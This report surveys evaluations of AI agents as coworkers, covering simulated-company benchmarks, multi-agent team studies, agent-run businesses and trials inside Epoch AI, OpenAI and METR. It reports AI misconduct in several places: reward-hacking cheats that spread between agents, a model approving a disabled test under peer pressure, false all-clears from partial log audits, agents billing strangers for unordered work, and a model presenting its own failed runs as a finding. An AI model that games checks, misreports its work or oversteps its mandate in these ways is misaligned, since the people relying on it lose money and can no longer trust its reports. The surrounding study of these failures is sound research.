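General capability was a poor guide to whether a model would keep a confidence. Across 15 models, the pass rate on the 36 checks on keeping confidences had a correlation of 0.30 with the capability index, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. For all other checks, the correlation was 0.87. Stronger models still did somewhat better at keeping confidences. The three strongest configurations failed 31.4% of these checks and the three weakest failed 48.2%. On all other checks, they failed 8.3% and 28.2% respectively.

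Random variation is unlikely to explain the low correlation. A model's failure rate on half the tasks predicted its rate on the other half reasonably well, with a reliability of 0.74. A standard correction for that much noise would raise the correlation only to about 0.35.

The finding has other weaknesses. It rests on 36 checks in 27 tasks, and human reviewers agreed with the grader less often on these than on other checks (81.7% compared with 93.6%). The researchers chose this ability from 22 after seeing the results, although the difference between the correlations held up in a test that accounted for this selection. It also held up when they removed the four models used to select the tasks. When they also removed two newer versions of those models, the difference shrank from 0.57 to 0.31 and was no longer statistically significant.

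If the finding holds, it fits the view that developers train many separate skills. Finding a file or the right colleague seems closer to the abilities that existing benchmarks measure, while keeping a secret may depend more on what a developer has taught the model to treat as its responsibility.

### Why the headline scores differ

These benchmarks all place an agent in a simulated company, but their best results range from under 8% to nearly 70%. The highest is from *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026), which uses 56 simulated nine-hour workdays. The agent has nine business systems, a company handbook and 15 colleagues. Besides its routine duties, it has to advance a project that requires several departments and includes parts only colleagues can complete. It passes a day if it meets every responsibility and does nothing forbidden. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 39 of the 56 days (69.6%), and Gemini 4 Carbon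 passed 55.4%. Thirteen of the 18 models passed fewer than 20%.

Using different models explains little of the range, as the overlapping results show. The CoworkerBench figures are from single runs at the highest effort tested.

| Model | ORGWorld | CoworkerBench | SWE-CoWork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.6% | 57.3% | – |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.4% | 55.3% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 50.0% | 7.9% |
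| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 47.0% | 6.9% |

GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 both score about 40 points lower on SWE-CoWork than on CoworkerBench. The obvious difference is the technical work, which consists of routine emails and schedules in CoworkerBench and thousands of lines of code in SWE-CoWork. A low score in a simulated company therefore does not always mean that an agent collaborates poorly.

Scores also depend on the unit of success. All three benchmarks in the table count a workday or an assignment as completed only if everything in it is right. CoworkerBench has between five and six checks per task on average. The average model passed about 80% of its checks but completed only about 38% of the workdays at its highest setting. WorkWorlds instead reports the share of individual criteria that agents met, so its 68.0% is not directly comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra's 68.2% in CoworkerBench, which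 is the share of whole days completed.

Agents can also struggle because they have too much to do at once. Microsoft's *CORPGEN advances AI agents for real work* reports that the completion rate of three agent systems fell from 16.7% to 8.7% as the number of simultaneous tasks rose from 12 to 46. A suite that tests each task separately would not reveal this effect. The systems are from early 2026, so the percentages are out of date.

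Scaffolds may also affect scores. Devin, a commercial software agent, passed 35.0% of single runs in CoworkerBench using Opus 5.5 at high effort. The same model passed 20.2% at low effort and 47.0% at maximum effort in the benchmark's own scaffold. The effort settings don't match, so these results don't isolate the scaffold's effect.

Part of the range may also come from how developers choose tasks. For CoworkerBench, AI agents generated 3,354 candidate days. An automatic filter on quality, diversity and difficulty passed 510 of them, and the researchers accepted 100. For each accepted task, at least one of four test models had failed at least once.

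Such a rule lowers scores more when an agent tends to fail the same days each time. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of the candidate days. Developers run it once on each day and keep only the days it fails. If it always fails the same days, it scores 0% on the finished benchmark. If its failures are random and equally likely on every day, it still scores about 80%. CoworkerBench's failures cluster by task, so the selection probably lowered its scores somewhat.

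CoworkerBench's rule was milder than the one for Harbor-Index, which kept only tasks that three leading models usually failed. It required only a single failure by the weakest test model, which passes fewer than a fifth of the final tasks. But CoworkerBench also filtered for difficulty, and nobody can calculate the combined effect without scores on the rejected days. GPT-6.2 Astra's 68.2% is therefore not an estimate of the share of ordinary workdays it could handle.

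Selection may have affected the comparisons between models. Three of the four test models are among the eleven in the final results, and the fourth is an earlier version of Claude Fable 5.2, so models that played no part in the selection have an advantage. Selection may also have exaggerated the gap between technical and organisational checks. If the test models failed mostly on organisational checks, keeping the days they failed would over-represent those failures.

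### Language models as colleagues

Language models or scripts play the human colleagues in these companies. If they behave unlike people, a score may reflect an agent's ability to work with other software. The best evidence on this comes from customer service, where simulated customers have been used for longer.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, concluded that τ-bench's simulated customers are unreliable substitutes for human ones. The same agent can score differently when a different model plays the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had people play the customer on 165 of the benchmark's tasks, with the same agent and grading rule, and found that the people behaved differently from the models.

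A simulation can be flawed even when the agent's score is stable. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) graded the simulated customers separately from the agent. A simulated customer that gives away information too early, invents facts or ends the conversation prematurely changes the test, even if the agent gets the same result. The most common fault found in the customers hardly showed in the agent's score.

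This limits what we can conclude from one of CoworkerBench's own checks. Barres and colleagues ran three agents on 30 tasks with three different models playing the coworkers, and found no significant change in any agent's success rate. This makes it less likely that the scores depend on the quirks of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but all three models could still share habits that people lack, such as patience with repeated questions. The researchers also checked the coworkers' behaviour directly and found that in 2.9% of graded runs, a coworker broke a rule in a way that could have affected a check. Leaving out those runs changed no success rate by more than 0.6 points. This suggests that the coworkers mostly followed their instructions, but it doesn't show that they behaved like people.

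It is unclear whether the scores are too high or too low. Simulated colleagues who always answer politely make a job easier than it would be in many offices. Simulated colleagues can also make a job harder. Those in Hsu and Lu's study, for example, never suggested whom else to ask. The colleagues in SWE-CoWork are played by a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, and Cornelißen notes that the study does not examine whether people would answer differently. ORGWorld's colleagues have lines written in advance, which makes the days easier to repeat but prevents colleagues from reacting to unexpected remarks.

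Each CoworkerBench task lasts one day, so the benchmark also cannot show how colleagues would treat an agent in the days after it revealed a secret. In a real office, they might stop telling it things, and its work would suffer even if it never repeated the mistake. A longer test with human coworkers could measure this. The professionals in the CoworkerBench study took the agent's role and worked with the same simulated colleagues, so their results cannot show how people would respond to an agent.

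## Experiments with agent teams and agent-run businesses

An agent that does well among simulated colleagues may still do badly in a team of other agents. A team's competence depends on how its members divide the work, pass on information and catch one another's mistakes, and a single agent's score measures little of this. Some researchers measure team competence by giving a team the same tasks as a single agent. Others have an agent run a whole company and measure how much money the company has at the end.

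### One agent compared with several

The most systematic comparison is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They ran nine models on six agent benchmarks, alone and in four kinds of team:

- Independent: the agents work separately, and a program joins their results without checking them.
- Centralised: one agent, the orchestrator, hands out the work and checks what comes back.
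- Decentralised: the agents discuss the task with one another until they agree.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the work, but members can also message each other.

Teams and single agents had similar computing budgets, so a team could not outperform a single agent just by using more computation. The table gives average success rates across the models, rounded to whole percentages.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
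|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 35% | 63% (centralised) | 55% (independent) |
| Workbench (office software) | 63% | 66% (decentralised) | 56% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | 35% (decentralised) | 21% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench (terminal tasks) | 34% | 35% (independent) | 28% (centralised) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | 44% (independent) |
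| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% (independent) |

Teams improved results on financial analysis because the work splits easily into separate parts. One agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third looked at operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. PlanCraft's tasks are short sequences in which each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object. The teams assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and they used up their budget on messages.

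Team structure also affected how often particular errors occurred. Agents left out necessary context in 16% to 25% of cases when working alone but in only 8% under an orchestrator, which could notice the omission. Coordination failures were most common in hybrid teams (12%, compared with 2% in centralised teams). Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures use the records of the runs to estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, not how often teams fail. Across all six benchmarks, independent teams failed 63% of the time and single agents 53%.

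The study's best-known result is a rule for predicting from a single agent's score whether a team will help. In the fitted model, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × B

where B is the single agent's score, in standard deviations from the average. The effect reaches zero when B is 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Below that, more agents should help, and above it they should hurt. The rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, though each involved only 20 tasks.

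The threshold is much less certain than a figure like 45% suggests. The 95% interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, and that uncertainty alone could put the crossing point anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. The rule also ignores task structure, which the table suggests matters more. Single agents scored almost the same on Finance-Agent and Terminal-Bench, but using a centralised team raised the Finance-Agent score by 28 percentage points and lowered the Terminal-Bench score by 7.

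Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on customer service with τ²-bench. Their team had an orchestrator that spoke to the customer, an agent that operated the database and an adviser on company policy. It did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and domain, and matched it in the other. In the two cases where the rule predicted a gain, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower than the single agent. With no budget limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while writing 5.5 times as much text.

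Part of the loss came from a fault in this particular team. The orchestrator had no description of the tools it was giving orders about, and the database agent exactly followed only about a quarter of the orchestrator's orders to change records. Yang and Shi built a corrected version but did not run it on the full set of tasks. The models were also small or mid-sized. The experiment is good evidence against applying the 45% rule without checking, but weaker evidence that teams are bad at customer service.

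Teams of agents do better than a single model on some questions that require no action. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) compares teams with a single model that answers the same question several times and takes the most common answer. Using a similar amount of compute, two team methods scored 1.3 and 2.7 points higher on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. The test doesn't involve shared files, where one agent could overwrite another's work, so these results are weak evidence of how well a team would run a department.

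### The cost of dividing information

Splitting a task among agents could lower the score because the pieces are hard to put together or because the agents communicate badly. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) separates these explanations. When one agent received both halves of the information, in the same form that two agents would each receive one half, it kept 93% to 99% of the score it reached with the complete information. For all eleven models, dividing the halves between two copies of the same model caused a further drop at least three times as large as the first. Communication between agents therefore accounted for most of the loss.

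In the coding tasks of *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), two agents each add one feature to the same program. They work on separate copies, and their changes must fit together. Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as a single agent adding both features. The agents could message each other at any time. Their messages reduced conflicting edits but did not make success more likely, because many were vague or late, and agents broke explicit promises about what they would change.

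Mert Cemri and colleagues published an earlier classification of such failures in 2025, with 14 types in three groups: faulty specifications, misalignment between agents, and weak verification. The broken promises in CooperBench fall under misalignment between agents. Kim and colleagues used the same groups to sort the errors in their study.

A company could avoid CooperBench's losses by giving both features to one agent. It has less choice when knowledge and authority are divided among different people. *SWE-Team-Bench* (Wang, Yuan and Jiang, 2026) turns 246 software repairs from SWE-bench into 250 team tasks of this kind. Four or five agents each act for a different employee, with private files and limited powers. Only the implementer can edit the program. A reviewer must approve the change, the code's owner must name the files that the approval covers, and only the agent in charge of testing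 can submit the result. In 150 of the tasks, an agent responsible for quality, security or releases must also sign off.

Wang, Yuan and Jiang score the repair separately from the process that led to it.

| Team (all members use the same model) | Repair passed the tests | Required process completed | Repair passed, among runs with a completed process |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 35.2% | 78.4% | 36.7% |
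| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.8% | 47.2% | 27.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13.6% | 53.2% | 18.8% |

A patch that had gone through review, approval and testing therefore still usually failed the final tests. Yet between 18% and 38% of each team's successful repairs came from runs that never completed the process. An evaluator who measured only process completion or only successful repairs would get a misleading picture of the team.

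However, a technical fault makes the repair rates too low. The agents worked on shortened copies of the program's files, which began with a two-line comment that the real files lack. In 225 of the 750 runs, the patch included part of that comment and could not be applied to the real program. If all of these patches were otherwise correct, the rates would rise to 54% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 66% for Opus 5.5 and 40% for DeepSeek, so the order of the best two models is uncertain.

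Another fault in the experiment produced more informative behaviour. The agents who had to approve the patch could not open some of the records they needed. With Opus 5.5, these agents withheld approval in 120 of 150 runs, and in 114 of those the team waited until its time ran out. Teams using the other two models more often submitted the patch without the required approval. An employee would probably have told someone that the records were unavailable, but nobody in the simulation could have restored them.

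The experiment has no result for a single agent with all the files and powers, so it does not show how much dividing them among a team hurt performance. It does show that a team can follow a procedure and still judge the product poorly, which matters for companies that rely on procedures to catch mistakes.

### What individual ability predicts

In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) separated teamwork from technical ability by scoring each model only on tasks that it could solve alone with full information. The model then did the same task in a small team where a teammate caused a problem, for example by withholding a fact or pressing for an unsafe shortcut. All 19 models scored 20 to 47 points lower than they did with a well-behaved teammate. General capability predicted much of the difference between models, but models with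 nearly equal capability differed by up to 11 points.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found almost no relationship between a model's capability and how well a group of its copies performed. Ten copies of a model had to help one another, which they could do without losing anything themselves. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50% of the best possible result, while the more capable o3 reached 17%. Across eight models, the correlation was 0.16. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the result does not rule out a strong relationship. However, the study tested whole groups, whereas Wu and colleagues tested one member at a time among mostly scripted or weaker partners.

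Some weaknesses appeared or worsened as teams grew. Claude Opus 5.5 approved switching off a required test in 22% of runs when one teammate asked, and in 43% to 48% when four or more were in favour. Fifteen neutral teammates had no such effect, so the increase came from pressure rather than team size. In another task, the agent had to check its teammates' work logs for misconduct. Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 never gave a false all-clear with one or four teammates, but with sixteen they gave one in 74% of runs, usually after opening only some of the logs. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol opened all sixteen every time. A test with one or two teammates would have missed this difference between the models.

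Teams of agents have still produced impressive work. Wu and colleagues mention new nanobodies (small antibody fragments) and a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Teams may be better suited to projects like these than to office work, because agents can explore many ideas in parallel and need only one that passes checking.

### How cheating spreads

A group can also change what its members are willing to do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one wrong test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to report any task they could not complete. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' earlier submissions, which the system had labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the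 agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

A low cheating rate in single-agent tests can therefore be misleading. If each of 16 agents has an independent 7% chance of cheating, there is a 69% chance that at least one will. If the system accepts that cheat, most of the other agents may cheat too.

The 94% comes from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and other models reacted differently. One accepted cheat in the record raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

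When an AI reviewer checked the code, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record still used it. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents cheated if the system had not yet accepted the cheat, compared with 82% if it had.

Telling single agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests was enough to make 30 of 68 cheat without any teammate's example, so group influence was not the only cause. Many of the experiments also showed a planted record to one agent at a time, so an evaluator could detect much of this tendency by adding such a record to an ordinary single-agent test.

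Measuring how far cheating spreads requires a group of agents. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. None of the code was labelled as accepted. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, so it is unclear how often cheating would start to spread this way in ordinary company work.

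### An agent in charge of a simulated company

Agents in team experiments are still given their tasks, whereas a business also has to decide which tasks are worth doing. In Chen, Narasimhan and Liu's *CEO-Bench* (2026), one agent runs a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. It starts with $1 million and no customers, and sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large clients. It cannot see how satisfied customers are or what they would pay, so it has to infer both from sales records and social media. Its score is the cash left at the end, and the run stops if the company goes bankrupt.

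Each of 16 models, all older than the current leading ones, ran the company three times. The table gives a selection.

| Manager | Bankruptcies in three runs | Final cash in the best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | $12.6 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | $11.3 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | $2.4 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 | $0.4 million |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | $0.03 million |
| Simple program with fixed rules | – | $15.8 million |

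The other eleven models also finished below $1 million in their best runs. The program with fixed rules used no AI model while running the company. It kept prices constant, concentrated on a few groups of customers and adjusted capacity to recent use. It won, but it had an advantage over the agents. Chen and colleagues tried many versions of the rules in the simulator and reported the best one, whereas an agent had to learn the market while running the company. The published results include no human manager, who would be a more useful comparison for an employer.

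Chen and colleagues designed CEO-Bench partly in response to Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulation of a vending-machine business. They argue that Vending-Bench involves too narrow a range of decisions and too stable a market, and that a supplier played by a language model can reward promises no real supplier would believe. In CEO-Bench, fixed formulas decide almost everything that customers and competitors do. This prevents an agent from profiting through implausible promises, but it also removes much of the persuasion and trust involved in real business.

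### What profit measures

Profit has an advantage over a task score as a measure of a whole business because it weights work by its consequences. An agent that writes good advertisements for a product nobody wants can get full marks for the advertisements while the business loses money. Profit also reflects tasks that nobody listed, such as noticing that a competitor has changed its prices.

But the measure is noisy. GPT-5.6 Sol's best run made it look nearly as good as Fable 5, but its other two runs ended in bankruptcy at around day 190. It averaged about $3.8 million if those two runs are counted as zero. All three runs used the same random seed, which keeps many chance events in the simulated market the same, so much of this variation probably came from the agent's own decisions. A real company would also face changing market conditions.

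Reporting the best of three runs favours erratic agents. Suppose one agent always finishes with $2 million, while another has a one-in-three chance of finishing with $6 million and otherwise goes bankrupt. Both average $2 million, but the erratic agent has a 70% chance of reaching $6 million at least once in three runs. Comparing averages reliably takes many more runs. If final cash has a standard deviation of $5 million and one agent is better by $2 million on average, an evaluator needs roughly 100 runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

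The result also depends on when the evaluation ends. GPT-5.5 had $6.6 million partway through its best run and $33,000 at the end. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol both finished their best runs with millions in cash but no customers. Finishing that way is sensible if nothing after day 500 counts, but an investor would prefer a company that still had a business.

Market conditions matter as much as timing. When Chen and colleagues removed the competitor, the task became much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6. An agent's profit in an easy market may therefore be a poor guide to how it would do in a harder one.

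### Seven businesses in 72 hours

A small trial with real money shows that profit can be uninformative over a short period. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each received $300, a computer, a bank account and an email address, and had 72 hours to make as much money as they could. Their only income was $5 that one agent paid itself. The agents spent about $360 in total, and the company paid another $2,800 to run the models.

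Each model had only one attempt, and the businesses attracted 11 genuine visitors in total. Even if each visitor had a 2% chance of buying something, there would have been an 80% chance of no sales, so the lack of sales is very weak evidence about the quality of what the agents were selling. There was also no human comparison, and many people with $300 and three days would earn nothing.

The records of the agents' actions are more useful. The agents sent 2,797 emails, many of them unsolicited. Qwen 3.8 set up a service that checks code, reached the limits on its email accounts, and began sending invoices instead because the payment company would deliver them. It billed strangers $12,350 for work they had not ordered. Grok 4.5 repeatedly sent offers to job seekers whose addresses it had collected from a public forum, then sent a smaller number of invoices. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents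 and cancelled the invoices. If a few recipients had paid before that, both agents would have shown a profit, and a ranking by profit would have put them ahead of the agents that were inactive for most of the three days.

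## Trials and records from real organisations

Most organisations that might use agents already have work to be done and a standard for judging it. They can give an agent some of that work, judge the results as they would an employee's, and keep records of what agents do in daily use. This evidence is less standardised than a benchmark's, because the tasks keep changing, but it comes from the work on which benchmark scores are supposed to predict performance.

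### Epoch AI's own work

In February 2026 Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, tried to get AI to do parts of his job, and it failed every task. Epoch AI has since expanded the attempt into a regular evaluation. Mantell and Stewart describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee, and one attempt per task without human help.

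*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a trial in which Epoch AI graded AI models' work against the requirements it sets for its staff. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch was content to automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

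Some of the mistakes were more serious than the term "missed requirement" suggests. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but limited their output to so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. In another, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style. The models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement.

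In November Hong repeated the exercise with newer models, and again none of the six met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre, so the verdict depends partly on whether the agent would replace an employee or a contractor. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which would make them unreliable reviewers of it.

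GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so an employer who relied on the index would have expected them to perform about equally. But the evidence for a real difference is modest. If the gap between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% margin around an average over 11 tasks is about 17 points either way. The result gives an employer good reason to test both models, but less reason to expect Fable 5.2 to be ahead in another organisation.

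The finding that no model met the standard on any task also depends on how Epoch AI chose the tasks. It removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and its staff now partly automate that step. Including the task with a score of 100% would have raised a 65% average over 11 tasks to about 68%. A test that excludes tasks AI has mastered cannot measure how much of an organisation's work AI already does.

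Hong and colleagues use the employee standard to explain why rising scores may have little economic effect for a long time. If agents improve from meeting 50% of the requirements on each of ten tasks to meeting 90%, the organisation still cannot hand over any of the tasks. It can hand over all ten at once if the next improvement brings them to 100%. The change is less abrupt when a flawed draft saves some time. If an employee needs ten hours to write a report but only six to correct an agent's version, the agent saves four hours without meeting the standard.

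The Remote Labor Index applies a similar threshold to freelance projects. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare each AI result with one by a paid professional, and the index reports the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The newest models do substantially better than their predecessors. The index counts whole projects, whereas the 65% in Hong and colleagues' article is a share of requirements. Epoch AI's result would be zero if it were counted in whole tasks. A reader who contrasted the 65% with an early best score of 2.5% on the index was therefore comparing different measures.

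### Delegated tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers give agents whatever work they want done, and the company estimates afterwards how often the agents succeeded. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October agents completed an estimated 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

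Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs (watching for faults while a model learns), but failed 75% of the time at writing inference code, the software that serves a finished model to its users. A forecast of the success rate on inference code based on the leading scores of about 80% on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro would have been too high by more than 50 points.

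The success rates also depend on how OpenAI classifies outcomes. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), explains that an AI agent judged which tasks had succeeded and that the figures exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes. If the October figures exclude them too, and 30% of the tasks were uncertain, the 46% would be consistent with an overall success rate from 32% to 62%.

In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI nevertheless announced in the same report that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. This claim is compatible with the success rates because it allows for human help and does not specify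 how often the system succeeds. It does not imply that the system finishes most day-long assignments alone.

### How changing delegation affects the rate

The Rundown AI points out that the mix of tasks changed between March and October. Researchers may have learned which tasks to delegate, which would raise the success rate even if the agents stayed the same. For example, suppose agents succeed on 60% of routine tasks and 10% of difficult ones. If the routine share of delegated tasks rose from 26% to 72%, the overall success rate would rise from 23% to 46%, so the change in delegation alone would account for the whole increase.

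The success rate can also fall while agents improve. Suppose a better model succeeds on 80% of routine tasks and 20% of difficult ones, and researchers respond by giving it mostly difficult work. If only 10% of its tasks are routine, its overall success rate is 26%. If 72% of the older model's tasks were routine, the researchers would see their success rate drop from 46% to 26%, even though the new model is better at both kinds of task.

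Grouping tasks by length, as OpenAI does, reduces this problem but does not remove it, because tasks of equal length can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. A company could separate the two effects by saving a sample of October's tasks and giving them to the model it used in March. It could also apply October's success rate for each kind of work to March's mix of tasks.

OpenAI's September report suggests that researchers were delegating more ambitious work over time, which would tend to lower the success rate. Between January and August, agents took on more of every kind of research work, particularly technical help and monitoring runs. High-level planning remained a tiny share of what the agents wrote. The success rate on delegated tasks therefore gives very little evidence about planning, which an organisation cannot do without.

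### METR's developer trials

An agent's success or failure at a task does not determine whether it helps its user or wastes their time. In a 2025 METR trial, sixteen experienced developers of large open-source programs listed 246 tasks from their own plans, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.

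The study drew attention because scores on coding benchmarks were rising quickly at the time. It tested early-2025 tools on programs the developers already knew well, so it is now mainly a historical result. It is still a useful example of how developers can work more slowly with tools that score well on benchmarks.

In February, by contrast, METR (2026) estimated from a follow-up with later tools that AI reduced task times by 18% among developers who had returned from the first trial and by 4% among new participants. The intervals run from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the first group and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the second, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

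METR thinks the true benefit could be much larger, because developers withheld some tasks from the study and sometimes declined to take part. A participant in the first trial explains in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that they held back important or daunting tasks so as not to risk having to do them without AI. Large, open-ended tasks, which AI might have helped with more, were also harder to describe for the study.

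A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on five of them and 50% on the other five, so it saves 30% overall. If the developer submits only the first five, because doing the others by hand is too unpleasant, the trial will measure a saving of 10%.

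METR concluded that AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were "only very weak evidence" of how much (quoted in Birchtree's *an update from the study that said devs were actually slower*). As AI becomes more useful, fewer people agree to work without it, so this kind of trial becomes harder to run just when its result would be most interesting. METR is changing the trial's design.

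Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's impressions. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median estimates were that AI made respondents three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Value should rise less than speed, because people can use AI to speed through tasks that weren't worth doing before. Respondents also estimated in retrospect that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around when the trial measured a slowdown in a different group of people.

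METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. METR suspects this is because they remembered its earlier finding that developers' impressions of their own speed can be quite unreliable.

### Two large rewrites

Other records cover whole projects. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Claude, supervised by one engineer, rewrote the original program of about 535,000 lines in 11 days.

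GitHub similarly rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), the new version has more than 800,000 lines of Rust and took about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work with a team's support, put the AI bill at about $120,000, and estimated that the project would once have taken a team a year or two. If that means six people for 18 months, it comes to nine person-years of work.

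These cases are hard to reconcile with the view that benchmark tasks are too small to support any conclusions about large projects. The work involved repairing faults and passing tests, which are skills that coding suites also measure. But a rewrite suits agents unusually well, because the old program specifies in detail what the new one must do, and engineers can automatically check the new program against it. Few decisions depend on customers, budgets or other departments, so in Barres and colleagues' terms, the work is technically difficult but organisationally fairly easy.

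The savings are also uncertain. GitHub has no second version written without agents for comparison, and the estimate of a year or two comes from the engineer who led the work. Engineers are more likely to write about a rewrite that succeeded than one they abandoned. The two projects show that a few people with agents can do work of this size quickly, but not how often such attempts succeed. A rewrite may also make a program faster or easier to maintain without giving customers a new product.

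### Inputs, activity and results

AI companies have the most detailed records of agents at work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring the speed-up requires evidence from inside the companies. That evidence includes inputs (such as computing and money), activity (such as experiments) and results (such as better models). The table gives examples from OpenAI and Anthropic.

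| Record | Kind | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| AI use by OpenAI's median researcher, at list prices | Input | Over $600 a day in August, $2,400 in October |
| Agent running time per OpenAI researcher | Input | 5.7 eight-hour days of agent time per day in October |
| Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI | Activity | A record in August 2026, since counting began in January 2025 |
| Share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude led | Activity | Under 1% in February, 26% in August |
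| Anthropic's improvement on well-defined benchmark tasks | Result | 1.9 times the historical rate |

Inputs such as spending and agent running time are the easiest measures to count but the least informative, because an agent that works all night on a failed approach adds to both. OpenAI's daily agent running time per researcher rose elevenfold, but this does not mean that its research output rose by the same factor.

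Measures of activity, such as the number of experiments, are closer to what the organisation wants but can mislead in other ways. OpenAI's available computing power grew along with the number of experiments, so agents may not have caused the increase. Total computing use can also hide shifts between projects. After new security restrictions on work with Astra in August, the computing power allocated to models of its class fell by a further 59.2% in a week. Researchers used about 85% of the freed computing power for other projects, so the total barely changed even though work on the most advanced model had slowed.

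A decline in activity can be a good sign. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours for researchers with technical problems saw attendance fall during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal help channel also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. If agents now answer these questions, researchers spend less time waiting for colleagues, and those colleagues have time to improve the systems. Success rates on research tasks would not measure this effect on the organisation.

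OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a second report with the same main title, followed in November. It lists lines of code and experiments under "Outputs", alongside a measure called "OpenAI ECI". Code and experiments are what a researcher produces day to day, but for the company they are steps towards a better model, and only OpenAI ECI concerns the model itself.

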